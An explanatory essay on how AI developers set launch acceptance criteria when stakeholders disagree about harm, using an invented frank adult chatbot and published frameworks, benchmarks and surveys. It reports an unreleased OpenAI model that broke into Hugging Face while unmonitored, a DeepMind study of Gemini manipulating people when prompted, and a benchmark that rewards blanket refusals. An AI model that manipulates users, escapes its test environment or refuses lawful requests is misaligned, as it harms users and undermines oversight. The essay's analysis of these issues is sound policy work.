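# Setting launch acceptance criteria for AI systems when stakeholders disagree about what counts as harm

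## What launch criteria are and where disagreement about harm enters

Launch acceptance criteria are conditions that an AI system has to meet before its developer releases it. The developer states them in advance, tests the system against them, and then releases the system, changes it or holds it back. Older industries have long worked this way. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, found that government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable in nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. In AI, developers mostly define this themselves.

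Such criteria sometimes stop a launch. In September 2026, OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The company had planned to release it in October, The Irish Times reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Setting such a bar requires someone to choose which harms to look for and how much of each to accept. The people a system affects often disagree about both choices.

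Suppose a company has built a chatbot for adults that will talk frankly about suicide, drugs and sex. Five parties, all acting in good faith, have a view on whether to release it. The product team wants to launch because it has seen users abandon chatbots that lecture them. A child-safety group expects teenagers to use it anyway. A civil-liberties group believes adults should be free to ask lawful questions without a company deciding what is good for them. Clinicians who treat suicidal and addicted patients care mostly about what happens after the conversation ends, and they don't all agree. The company's lawyers are concerned about how courts and regulators will respond.

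### The vocabulary

Much of the language comes from product safety. The definitions of "hazard", "risk" and "residual risk" below are from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), guidance from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards. All the chatbot figures are made up.

| Term | Meaning | In the chatbot case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | A setback to someone's interests | A user overdoses after the chatbot states a wrong dose. |
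| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The chatbot talks about doses and sometimes gets them wrong. |
| Severity | How bad the harm would be | A fatal overdose is more severe than a night of vomiting. |
| Probability | How likely the harm is | One drug conversation in 50,000 leads to a fatal overdose. |
| Risk | The probability and the severity of a harm, taken together | Each drug conversation carries a one-in-50,000 chance of a death. |
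| Residual risk | The risk left after safeguards are in place | A dose checker brings the chance down to one in 400,000. |
| Risk tolerance | How much residual risk a person or body is willing to accept | The product team would accept one in 400,000 and the child-safety group would not. |
| Acceptance criterion | A condition, stated before testing, that a system must meet before launch | The chatbot must offer crisis help when a user clearly states an intention to die. |
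| Threshold | The value on a scale at which the decision changes | It must do so in at least 95% of test conversations. |
| Gate | A criterion that blocks launch if the system fails it, whatever the other results | A score of 94% stops the launch even if every other test comes back perfect. |

The entry for harm is deliberately loose, because the standard definitions already take sides. ISO/IEC confine harm to injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment. The US standards agency NIST casts the net wider. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, includes harm to groups, communities and society, and names threats to civil liberties among the negative impacts of AI. On the ISO/IEC wording, an adult whom the chatbot refuses to answer has suffered nothing unless their health gets worse. On NIST's wording the civil-liberties group at least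 has a case. (Laws that deal only with catastrophe set the bar far higher than either.)

### From a definition to a decision

Suppose the clinicians define one harm as the chatbot failing to point a user to human help after the user clearly states an intention to die. Testers turn this definition into 1,000 scripted conversations. Raters, who may be people or models used in their place, read each reply and mark whether it refers the user to human help. They find a referral in 962 conversations, a score of 96.2%. The threshold is 95%, so the chatbot passes, and the company launches it if no other criterion blocks the launch.

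If the civil-liberties group writes the definition, harm occurs when an adult asks a lawful question and gets a hotline number instead of an answer. The same chatbot scored 96.2% on the other test by offering crisis help at the first mention of death, but on this test that behavior produces failures, such as when a novelist is researching a plot or a man is trying to understand how his brother died.

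The Youth AI Safety Institute, an arm of the US children's media group Common Sense Media, went through all of these steps with a real product. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and features for accounts of 13- to 17-year-olds, on August 18, 2026. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which appeared that October, testers ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The institute treats five severe harms as "Red Lines", and the product fell below its 95% threshold on three of them. ChatGPT also missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought warranted. The verdict was "Unacceptable Risk", with a call to keep teenagers off ChatGPT altogether, for a product that its maker had judged fit to release seven weeks earlier. (The institute takes some of its money from companies whose products it reviews,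 and reports that it keeps full editorial independence.)

In its account of its method, the Youth AI Safety Institute explains that it chose a 95% threshold because a missed disclosure can be fatal, but does not demand perfection because humans miss things too. Clinical guidance and expert advice inform the figure. Clinical guidance can establish how dangerous a missed disclosure is, but it is hard to see how it could single out 95% over 93% or 98%. The institute's *Making AI Safety Evaluations Smarter* acknowledges the general problem that a parent or school cannot tell from a score alone whether a product is safe enough to use.

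Developers of the most capable models often take a shortcut through these steps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that they mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards or stop release. Using ability as a proxy for risk weakens the link to any particular person coming to any particular harm. It also works poorly for harms that no ability test reveals, such as violations of fundamental rights. There is also no accepted way to combine results. The paper lists as unresolved whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable, which amounts to asking which criteria should be gates.

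### Five ways to disagree

The parties involved with the chatbot can disagree in five ways, which are worth distinguishing because evidence helps a lot with some and hardly at all with others.

Stakeholders can disagree about whether an outcome is a harm. Suppose an adult asks a chatbot how long to wait between doses of MDMA and gets an accurate answer. The civil-liberties group sees no harm in the answer and would have counted a refusal as harm. The child-safety group thinks that a chatbot discussing party drugs in a friendly way makes drug use look normal, and counts that as harm. Research could show whether some users who are refused go to worse sources and end up in hospital. If they do, refusing causes injury, which even the narrow ISO/IEC definition covers. But other users will only be annoyed, and no study can establish whether their annoyance should count as harm.

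Stakeholders can also disagree about whose harm counts. If a fifteen-year-old enters a false birth date, the product team would exclude harm to her because she has broken the terms of use. ISO/IEC lean toward including it, since they require drafters of standards to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse and ask for particular care over consumers who are vulnerable because of their age. When testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute registered on ChatGPT as adults and then told it they were 13, the accounts never switched to the teen settings. Such tests can show that minors will get access, but not whether a product for adults should be responsible for harm to them. The choice of rater raises a similar problem. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) draws on work by Ali and colleagues in which men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did, so a single label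 on a test item can reflect one group's idea of harm without anyone having chosen it.

Assessing severity involves both measurement and value judgment. Everyone agrees that a missed crisis referral is bad. Most would also agree that it is bad for company staff to read a suicidal user's messages to catch the misses. Clinicians can measure injuries, relapses and deaths, but they have no clinical measure for weighing one death against ten thousand adults who stop confiding in the chatbot because someone might be reading their messages.

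In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Prompts involving self-harm, harm to children or crime drew higher ratings than those involving psychological or social harms. Raters disagreed most about prompts in the middle-to-high range. One prompt that split them asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents, the kind of question the invented chatbot would have to handle. Features of the prompts explained about 27% of the variation in ratings, and the raters' own traits about 2%. The second figure is small partly because Li and colleagues had picked prompts that ranged from harmless to plainly harmful. A single rating also combines several possible disagreements. Someone who gives the self-harm question an 80 may think the outcome terrible, think it likely, or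 suspect that a teenager is asking.

Evidence should be most useful for estimating probability, such as how often the chatbot misses a clear disclosure, though a test may not find the true rate. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* conversations in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and setting that equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So a perfect result in 1,000 test conversations is still compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million real conversations. Even that assumes that the test resembles real use, which NIST warns it may not. The Youth AI Safety Institute encountered this problem when its testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with linked parents, and no parent got an alert. Alerts came only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations behind them. Two honest teams, one using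 new accounts and one using old ones, would therefore have reported different rates, a difference that more testing can resolve.

The last source of disagreement is how much harm is tolerable. Suppose the parties agree on everything else, including that the chatbot misses 4 in 100 clear disclosures. Of 10,000 users who make one, 9,600 get a referral and 400 do not. The product team emphasizes the 9,600, some of whom would otherwise have told nobody, while the child-safety group emphasizes the 400. More data would make these numbers more precise, but it would not settle whether 400 missed referrals are tolerable.

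The standard definitions don't help much here because they leave the judgement to different people. ISO/IEC says tolerable risk depends on "the current values of society", while NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its own objectives and prescribes no level. Even the well-known figures from other industries rest on a choice. Ziosi and colleagues report that US aviation guidance limits failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers can show that an aircraft meets this limit, but they can't derive the limit itself from data about aircraft.

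Any company that launches an AI system has a risk tolerance, but developers often avoid stating it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer's framework at 4% on setting a risk tolerance. That developer ruled out certain risks of "severe harm" without defining the phrase, and promised to reduce risks to an "acceptable" level. Its capability thresholds served as unstated tolerances.

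### Why the launch needs one answer anyway

All five parties can keep disagreeing after launch. But when an adult asks the question about MDMA, the chatbot either answers it or doesn't, and either way it follows somebody's view of harm over another's, at least for now. Different settings for different users reduce the problem but don't remove it, because someone with authority to approve the launch still has to choose the default and decide who may change it.

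Besides launching or scrapping a product, a company can delay it, restrict it or add safeguards. But waiting until everyone agrees about harm is also a decision, and it favors whoever prefers things as they are. OpenAI's planned adult option for ChatGPT is a real counterpart to the invented chatbot. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper, describes months of postponements that ended with no launch date. Meanwhile, adults who ask ChatGPT for erotic content face the same restrictions as before.

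Not launching may do little harm when the disputed content is erotica, but it may do more when the subject is suicide. A man who would have told the chatbot about his plans may tell nobody, or may tell another chatbot that has no safeguards. Such people are very hard to count. Harms from launching show up in transcripts and lawsuits, while harms from not launching leave almost no record, so a company that counts only what it can see will underestimate the second kind. The usual definition of risk adds to this bias because it multiplies the probability of harm by its severity and leaves out benefits. Commercial pressure pushes toward launching, often more strongly. NIST warns that trying to eliminate negative risk entirely can be counterproductive, though it also holds that deployment should stop where severe harms are actually occurring. Some developers weigh benefits explicitly, but Ziosi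 and colleagues doubt that cost-benefit analysis suits this purpose, because it struggles with harms that nobody can quantify.

### What experts think about setting thresholds

If evidence can't fix the tolerable level, it matters a good deal who sets it. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts in AI policy and research who should set thresholds. Of the 379 experts invited, 268 were from the OECD's AI expert network and 111 were researchers from outside it. In September and October 2024, 166 took part. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and could skip any. Between 126 and 128 answered the statements on who should set thresholds.

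| Who should set thresholds | Mean agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The statement on panels listed governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people as possible members. Companies acting alone got the lowest score of all 98 statements, probably because participants agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that companies may downplay risks to stay under a threshold (1.44). When companies downplay risks, a dispute about how much risk to accept can look like a dispute about how likely harm is. Participants also wanted input from the people most affected (1.04), somewhat less than from academics (1.43) and more than from the general public (0.66).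 Some cautioned that affected people may lack the technical knowledge to contribute much.

The experts gave much less guidance on what the thresholds should be or how strictly to apply them. Expert opinion (0.63), comparison with other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59) got similarly mild support as ways to justify a risk threshold. One statement held that, because risk estimates are unreliable, exceeding a risk threshold should not automatically bar deployment. Its mean score was 0.00, so the experts as a group neither agreed nor disagreed. They showed much stronger support (1.27) for pausing development and deployment when a model crosses a "red line", meaning a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Support for telling an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold differed by employer, averaging 0.5 among private-sector participants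 and 1.33 among everyone else.

A public consultation on the OECD's website ran from July 26 to October 1, 2024. It asked six open questions and drew 45 participants, at least three of whom had also taken the survey. Like the survey respondents, the participants wanted several kinds of people involved, with 12 stressing expert assessment and 8 stressing public consultation. Thirteen discussed thresholds based on the probability and severity of harm, and one objection was that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

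Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive rather than authoritative, which seems right. The sample was small, about 65% of those who answered the question on gender were men (another 9% preferred not to say), and 31% of those who gave a country lived in the United States. The questionnaire had no question on whether thresholds are a good idea, and some participants doubted that they are. It also dealt with highly capable general-purpose models, so the findings apply only loosely to a chatbot that talks about sex. Still, the preference for panels over companies alone is too large to be explained by wording. The survey leaves open how a panel would work, since none of the 98 statements concerned how members who disagree should arrive at one figure, a problem that a panel of the chatbot's five parties would face immediately.

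## Writing the definition of harm

Before a panel can agree on one figure, it must agree on what the figure counts. People who draft launch policies usually name a number of deaths or a sum of money, describe the harm in ordinary words, list categories of hazardous content, or list the rights and interests that a product must not damage. Choosing among these definitions settles many arguments before testing starts.

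### Counts and plain descriptions

A numerical threshold is the easiest definition of harm to apply after the event. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers risks of "severe harm", including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses in a single incident. OpenAI wrote the document to meet its legal duties in California and Europe, and the figures match those in a California statute, SB 53. Unlike the framework, the statute, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also counts serious injuries, but it applies only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

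The threshold of 50 people is arbitrary. An analysis for the California Assembly gives the threshold in an earlier draft as more than 100 people, and a later analysis for the Assembly gives it as 50. The billion-dollar threshold is the same in both.

OpenAI has a second definition in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, where severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company said it set the threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. It acknowledges that its two documents may define catastrophe differently, since one describes its own approach and the other meets legal requirements.

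Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, without a numerical threshold, and gives existential threats and the fundamental destabilization of global systems as examples. Anthropic deals with statutory thresholds in separate documents, so it doesn't have to rewrite the policy whenever a legislature changes a figure. Without a number in the definition, nobody can argue that a disaster with 49 deaths falls just short of it. But honest readers can disagree about whether a given disaster qualifies, and Anthropic is the first to make that judgment. For novel chemical and biological weapons, the policy does give a benchmark of consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

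The table applies these definitions to four invented events. In the two attacks, a model has given expert help with a chemical weapon.

| Event | SB 53 | OpenAI's governance framework | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Anthropic's policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One attack kills 200 people | Counts | Counts | Too few deaths | Probably too small |
| One attack seriously injures 60 people and kills nobody | Counts | Below the stated figure | Too few injuries | Probably too small |
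| Bad drug advice kills 3,000 people in a year, one at a time | No single incident | No single incident | Enough deaths | Open to argument |
| A covert campaign swings a national election | No deaths or property damage | Counts as "harmful manipulation" | No deaths, and the cost is unclear | Open to argument |

(OpenAI's governance framework introduces its figures with the word "including", so an event that misses them might still count.)

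The attack that kills 200 people is severe harm under the other OpenAI text but not under the Preparedness Framework, which generally requires far more deaths. The drug deaths are severe harm only under the Framework, because its definition doesn't require the deaths to come from one incident.

The drug deaths matter most for the invented chatbot. People who overdose or kill themselves after talking to a chatbot die in separate incidents, so a single-incident rule would exclude nearly all of these deaths, however many there were. The rule may suit weapons and cyberattacks, but the five parties would be unwise to adopt it for the chatbot.

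### Lists of hazards

A list of hazard categories gets much closer to what a chatbot might do on an ordinary day. The best-documented example is the AILuminate benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium of companies and academics. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes how a small group of authors drafted the categories over ten weeks, with comments from a larger working group at weekly meetings. They interviewed 12 outside civil society experts and reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies, more than 50 safety datasets and the community guidelines of at least ten companies' trust and safety teams. Then they wrote test prompts and used them to revise the definitions.

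The group gave priority to a category if the harm was widely and internationally recognized as illegal, or if it posed particularly heightened risks to society or to individuals. This produced 13 categories, of which the first version tested seven. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, present version 1.0, which tests 12:

- violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation
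- suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons
- hate, defamation, privacy and intellectual property
- sexual content, and specialized advice on health, law, money or elections

Each category comes with wording for acceptable and unacceptable replies, so a rater can use the list directly, which is its great advantage. But the wording gives some odd results when applied to the invented chatbot.

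A reply may give information about suicide but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. The same category allows encouragement of smoking or extreme sports, because self-harm isn't the aim. Drugs have no category of their own, and unlawful use of regulated substances falls under nonviolent crimes. A reply that helps an adult to smoke therefore passes and one that helps her to take MDMA fails, regardless of which is more dangerous, because the test is whether the use is legal. Raters would still have to decide whether telling her how long to wait between doses informs her about drug use or enables it.

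The guidance requires health advice to include a disclaimer and tells raters not to judge whether the advice is accurate. A reply that recommends twice the safe daily dose of a common painkiller can therefore pass in this category if it suggests seeing a doctor, while a reply that gives the correct dose without a disclaimer fails. Ghosh and colleagues list inaccurate medical advice among the hazards that the benchmark leaves out, which is a large gap for a chatbot whose most obvious lethal risk is giving a wrong dose.

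Sexual content is a "contextual" hazard, meaning that a company can switch the category off for products intended to include it. When the category is on, clinical descriptions and encouragement of consensual sex pass, but pornography and erotic chat fail.

The benchmark also leaves out bias, environmental impact and expert attackers. It tests one prompt and one reply at a time and excludes hazards that emerge only over longer exchanges. Some of these omissions follow from its purpose, which Peter Mattson of MLCommons described in AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) as product safety, meaning hazards from users or to users. Others reflect the working group, which consisted mainly of researchers and engineers, wrote its guidelines in line with US cultural norms and held no public comment period.

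The benchmark also omits refusals of safe requests. The 2024 paper acknowledged that these refusals restrict free expression, but its authors lacked the resources to test for them. Version 1.0 grades a system on its share of violating replies, so a chatbot that refused everything would do very well. MLCommons discourages tuning a system to refuse the benchmark's topics and may exclude companies that do it. This policy deters gaming but doesn't measure needless refusals.

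The clinicians in the invented case would instead object that the same reply can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. MLCommons commissioned a study on this from Brainstorm, a psychiatry lab at Stanford. The lab sorted prompts by the level of suicidal thinking they show, so that experts could judge each reply with that level in mind. Ghosh and colleagues say a future release may adopt the scheme.

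### Lists of rights and interests

A list of rights defines harm by what a person loses, so it can include harms that leave nobody injured, such as a company reading private messages. NIST's mention of civil liberties is an example of such a list.

Its weakness is that it doesn't distinguish large harms from small ones. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, complained that a definition of harm that simply included psychological and economic harm had "no calibration", and asked for a test of material harm. The word "material" would help lawyers, who are used to arguing about it, but it would not help the child-safety and civil-liberties groups much, because they disagree about which losses are material. Rights also conflict, as when a suicidal user has an interest both in privacy and in someone noticing that they are at risk.

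For a consumer chatbot, a hazard list is the best basis for tests, and a rights list is the best way to find what the hazard list missed. Counts are more useful for deciding when a problem has become an emergency.

### Worse off than what?

All these definitions leave open what the harmed person's situation should be compared with. On the counterfactual comparative account, which *Counterfactual harm* (2022) calls the most widely accepted definition, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. If *u*₁ is how well off a person is after the chatbot's reply and *u*₀ is how well off they would otherwise have been, the harm is

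max(0, *u*₀ − *u*₁).

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses a measure of this kind, in which expected harm can never fall below zero, so one person's gain cannot cancel another's loss.

Suppose 10,000 adults ask the chatbot how to space doses of MDMA. It answers all of them and 20 end up in hospital, but 30 would have if it had refused. The average user is better off with the answer, but some of the 20 might have stayed out of hospital without it. Perhaps the answer kept 25 people out of hospital and put 15 others in, because a friendly reply led them to take a drug they would have skipped. If staying out of hospital is worth 1 and going in is worth 0, the harm is 15 in 10,000 and the benefit is 25 in 10,000. A trial could estimate how many people go to hospital with and without the answer, but it couldn't find the 15, since nobody can both get the answer and not get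 it. The totals are compatible with any number of people harmed from 0 to 20.

All of this takes refusal as the baseline. If a nurse on a drugs helpline had answered instead, perhaps only 12 people would have gone to hospital, and the same chatbot would look worse than the alternative. *Counterfactual harm* recommends measuring against a specific default action or policy instead of assuming that the alternative is always to do nothing. Someone has to choose that default, because the mathematics doesn't determine it.

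The counterfactual account also has trouble with substitutes. If the chatbot gives a suicidal man a method that another chatbot would have given him a minute later, he is no worse off than he would have been, so by this account the first chatbot has not harmed him. Most people would find that hard to accept. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) defines harm in terms of causes and a default level of wellbeing. Apart from the role of that default, the two accounts differ roughly where a different action would have left the person no better or worse off. But someone still has to set the default level, which is itself a baseline.

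Developers face the same choice when they judge a whole release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what other available systems already pose. A model reaches OpenAI's second tier for chemical and biological risk if it gives novices meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons if a well-resourced team could use it to do what would otherwise require one of a small number of leading specialists, where "otherwise" means, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The thresholds concern different weapons and different people, and their baselines fall on either side of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Help that a 2023 chatbot could already give might count as new against OpenAI's baseline but would not against Anthropic's.

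Both companies froze the baseline, and there is a good reason to. If each of ten releases raises a risk by 5% over the one before, every release looks minor next to its predecessor, yet the tenth leaves the risk 63% above where it began. The drawback is that a frozen baseline drifts away from the real alternatives. If free rivals already offer the same help, holding back one more model may prevent very little. (SB 53 has a baseline of its own, since it leaves out information that is publicly accessible in similar form from sources other than AI models.)

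The choice of baseline also determines whether a refusal can be harmful. A refusal does no harm by definition if the baseline is silence, because it leaves the user where he was, but it can do serious harm compared with what a good librarian would have told him. Much of the dispute between the civil-liberties group and the child-safety group comes from this difference in baseline.

### Offense, chosen risks and public debate

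Some complaints, such as offense, don't fit any of these definitions well, because almost any frank conversation will offend somebody. AILuminate counts a reply as hateful only if it demeans people for sensitive personal characteristics, and allows contempt for their profession, politics or criminal history. This rule is workable in other cases, but it doesn't settle how a rater should judge a chatbot's joke about addicts. The clinicians see addiction as a medical condition, while some users see it as a record of illegal conduct.

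Risks that people choose are harder to classify. The civil-liberties group would say that an informed adult who takes MDMA and has a bad night has not suffered a harm that the chatbot should answer for. That is plausible for a healthy person planning a party. The clinicians would point out that some of their patients ask a chatbot about drugs while drunk, at three in the morning, after years of addiction. A definition that excludes chosen risks needs a criterion for when a choice counts, and a chatbot would have difficulty applying it.

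Damage to public debate has no obvious victim. If a chatbot nudges a million people toward one view of drug policy, it may leave none of them noticeably worse off. There is no single incident to count, and a product-safety benchmark like AILuminate doesn't measure this kind of damage.

### Manipulation before and after launch

Manipulation is the harm that developers have tried hardest to define. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) treat it as persuasion that bypasses a person's ability to reason. They separate two harms. Process harm is the attempt itself, which disrespects the person's right to decide even if it fails. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt succeeds and the new belief or action goes against the person's interests. They note that the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where these cause or are likely to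 cause significant harm. They argue that tests before launch should cover the process too, because the model's behavior is what testers can reliably observe at that stage.

The Google DeepMind team tested the company's own Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Participants rated their belief about a question of public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. Some then chatted with the model for at least five turns, while a control group read cards that also favored one side. The researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics in some chats, and in others gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive. Afterwards, participants rated their belief again and could commit to an action or put money behind it.

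The model manipulated people when prompted to, and it could change their beliefs and behavior. Results differed between subjects and between countries. How often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how often it succeeded, so a low count of tactics does not establish low impact. The outcome measure also counts honest persuasion, and for ethical reasons the experiments could not induce real harm.

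OpenAI takes a different view of when to act. Its governance framework lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk but calls its approach exploratory and sets no tiers for it, unlike its other risk categories. The company holds that measures such as monitoring after launch are the best way to address many of these risks, including influence operations. A year earlier, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would stop assessing models for persuasion before release and would rely on its terms of service and on monitoring. An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI told them this seemed reasonable because the risk is amorphous and hard to evaluate before deployment. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) gives that view some support, since it found that a ranking of models by manipulation on one task doesn't carry over to another.

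The objection is that monitoring can't be an acceptance criterion, because it begins after launch. The timing of the change also bothered critics. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's recent models had already risen to "medium" on persuasion. Goldman and Kahn report that the company had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium, so one more step up would have blocked a launch. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn it would be troubling if companies deprioritized risks just as their systems were "inching up" on them. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at several policy institutes, objected that persuasion may be especially dangerous for children and people who know little about AI.

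OpenAI's position is strongest for influence operations, because the evidence is in the coordinated behavior of many accounts, which a test of one model would miss. It is much weaker for a chatbot that makes a lonely user feel guilty for logging off. Testers can script that conversation before launch, and the DeepMind studies show that they can also measure effects on real people. A sensible definition would include attempts at manipulation in the launch test and leave the wider effects on public debate to monitoring.

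### A definition for the chatbot

The five parties could write the following definition without first resolving their differences. Harm means any of the things below, whether they happen to a user or to someone else.

| Clause | Status |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Death, injury or worsening illness to which a reply materially contributes, including deaths that occur separately | Agreed |
| 2. A reply that enables or encourages suicide, self-injury or disordered eating, even if the user doesn't act on it | Agreed, though the clinicians want raters to consider how suicidal the user seems |
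| 3. Anything in clauses 1 and 2 when the user is a minor who gave a false age | Disputed: the product team would leave it out |
| 4. Injury from a risk that an informed adult chose to take | Disputed: the civil-liberties group would exclude it if the information was accurate, and the clinicians would keep it for people with addictions |
| 5. A refusal or a lecture in reply to an adult's lawful question | Disputed: the civil-liberties group insists on it, and the lawyers would rather not call a refusal harm in writing |
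| 6. A reply that exploits fear, guilt or loneliness to change a decision or prolong the conversation | Disputed: the product team wants evidence of a bad outcome as well |
| 7. Making drug use look normal | Disputed: only the child-safety group would include it |
| 8. For clauses that depend on an outcome, the comparison is with what the user would have found through an ordinary web search | Disputed: the clinicians prefer a trained helpline worker, and the child-safety group prefers a world without the chatbot |

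Clause 8 changes the results of clauses 1 and 4. If a web search turns up the same facts about MDMA, an accurate answer from the chatbot adds little or no harm compared with the search. Compared with the helpline nurse, the same answer adds eight hospital visits for every 10,000 people who ask, based on the invented figures above.

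## Who decides inside AI companies

Six of the eight clauses in the chatbot's definition of harm are still in dispute. Somebody has to rule on them before testers can start work, and somebody has to review the results and approve or refuse the launch. At large AI companies, the chief executive or a few senior colleagues usually make these decisions.

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a procedure for this decision. The procedures show in some detail who may overrule whom, but they deal with catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. They would apply to the invented chatbot only if the model behind it were unusually capable, and even then they wouldn't require anyone to consider drug advice or teenagers.

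### OpenAI

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a launch decision has six steps:

1. Staff run automated tests of the model's abilities. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold.
2. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of leaders from different parts of the company.
3. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it is unsure, it can ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts.
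4. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on how severe harm could come about, how well each safeguard works and how much risk is left. The group then recommends launch, asks for more testing, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes changes.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to launch and accepts any residual risk.
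6. A committee of the board can review the decision and demand reports. The board can reverse it.

The test scores don't settle step 3, since the group also weighs how good the tests were and whatever other evidence it has.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can object to a launch and ask for a delay, but it can't impose one. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, as well as its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Leadership can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" and is supposed to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The board can impose a delay, but the framework doesn't require the board's consent before a launch.

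Outsiders have no vote at OpenAI, but the company may hire them to test a model or its safeguards. The advisory group may also ask independent experts for an opinion, which becomes part of the evidence. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and they can report suspected violations.

OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 adds a written justification for accepting the risk, partly because the EU's code of practice requires companies to explain such decisions. The justification must include foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. The framework also gives the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight of the largest risks for EU purposes. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for the details of who decides.

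### The rewrite of OpenAI's framework

That framework may not last much longer. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out cyberattack abilities at the framework's highest level, "Critical", in Astra, a model it had not released. The company announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), along with a pause on any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

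*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company said on August 18 it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fit the systems the company was building. One reason was Astra, and the other was that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* names the same two events as signs of growing risk.

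The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is still the best public guide to who decides at the company, which does not appear to have published a replacement by early December 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, still used the framework to rate Astra as Critical. Four weeks later, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that OpenAI was working on a separate framework for the safety evidence it should have before continuing a training run. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described OpenAI's safeguards from training through to release.

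The Astra episode also showed how much freedom the people in charge have. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. The framework also calls for the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. So OpenAI had to decide which safeguards were good enough when it already had a model waiting, which is a bad time to decide because acceptance criteria are supposed to be set before testing.

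### Anthropic

The main procedure in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version that took effect on July 8, 2026, follows a regular schedule rather than individual launches. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the models it has released and some it uses only internally. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed publicly, it publishes a separate analysis.

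The company's own experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then look for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any releases that depend on it can go ahead. The report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks, so both officers consider benefits as well as risks.

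Only then do they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board. In the ordinary case neither has to agree. (A board can always dismiss a chief executive, but that is a drastic way to delay a product.)

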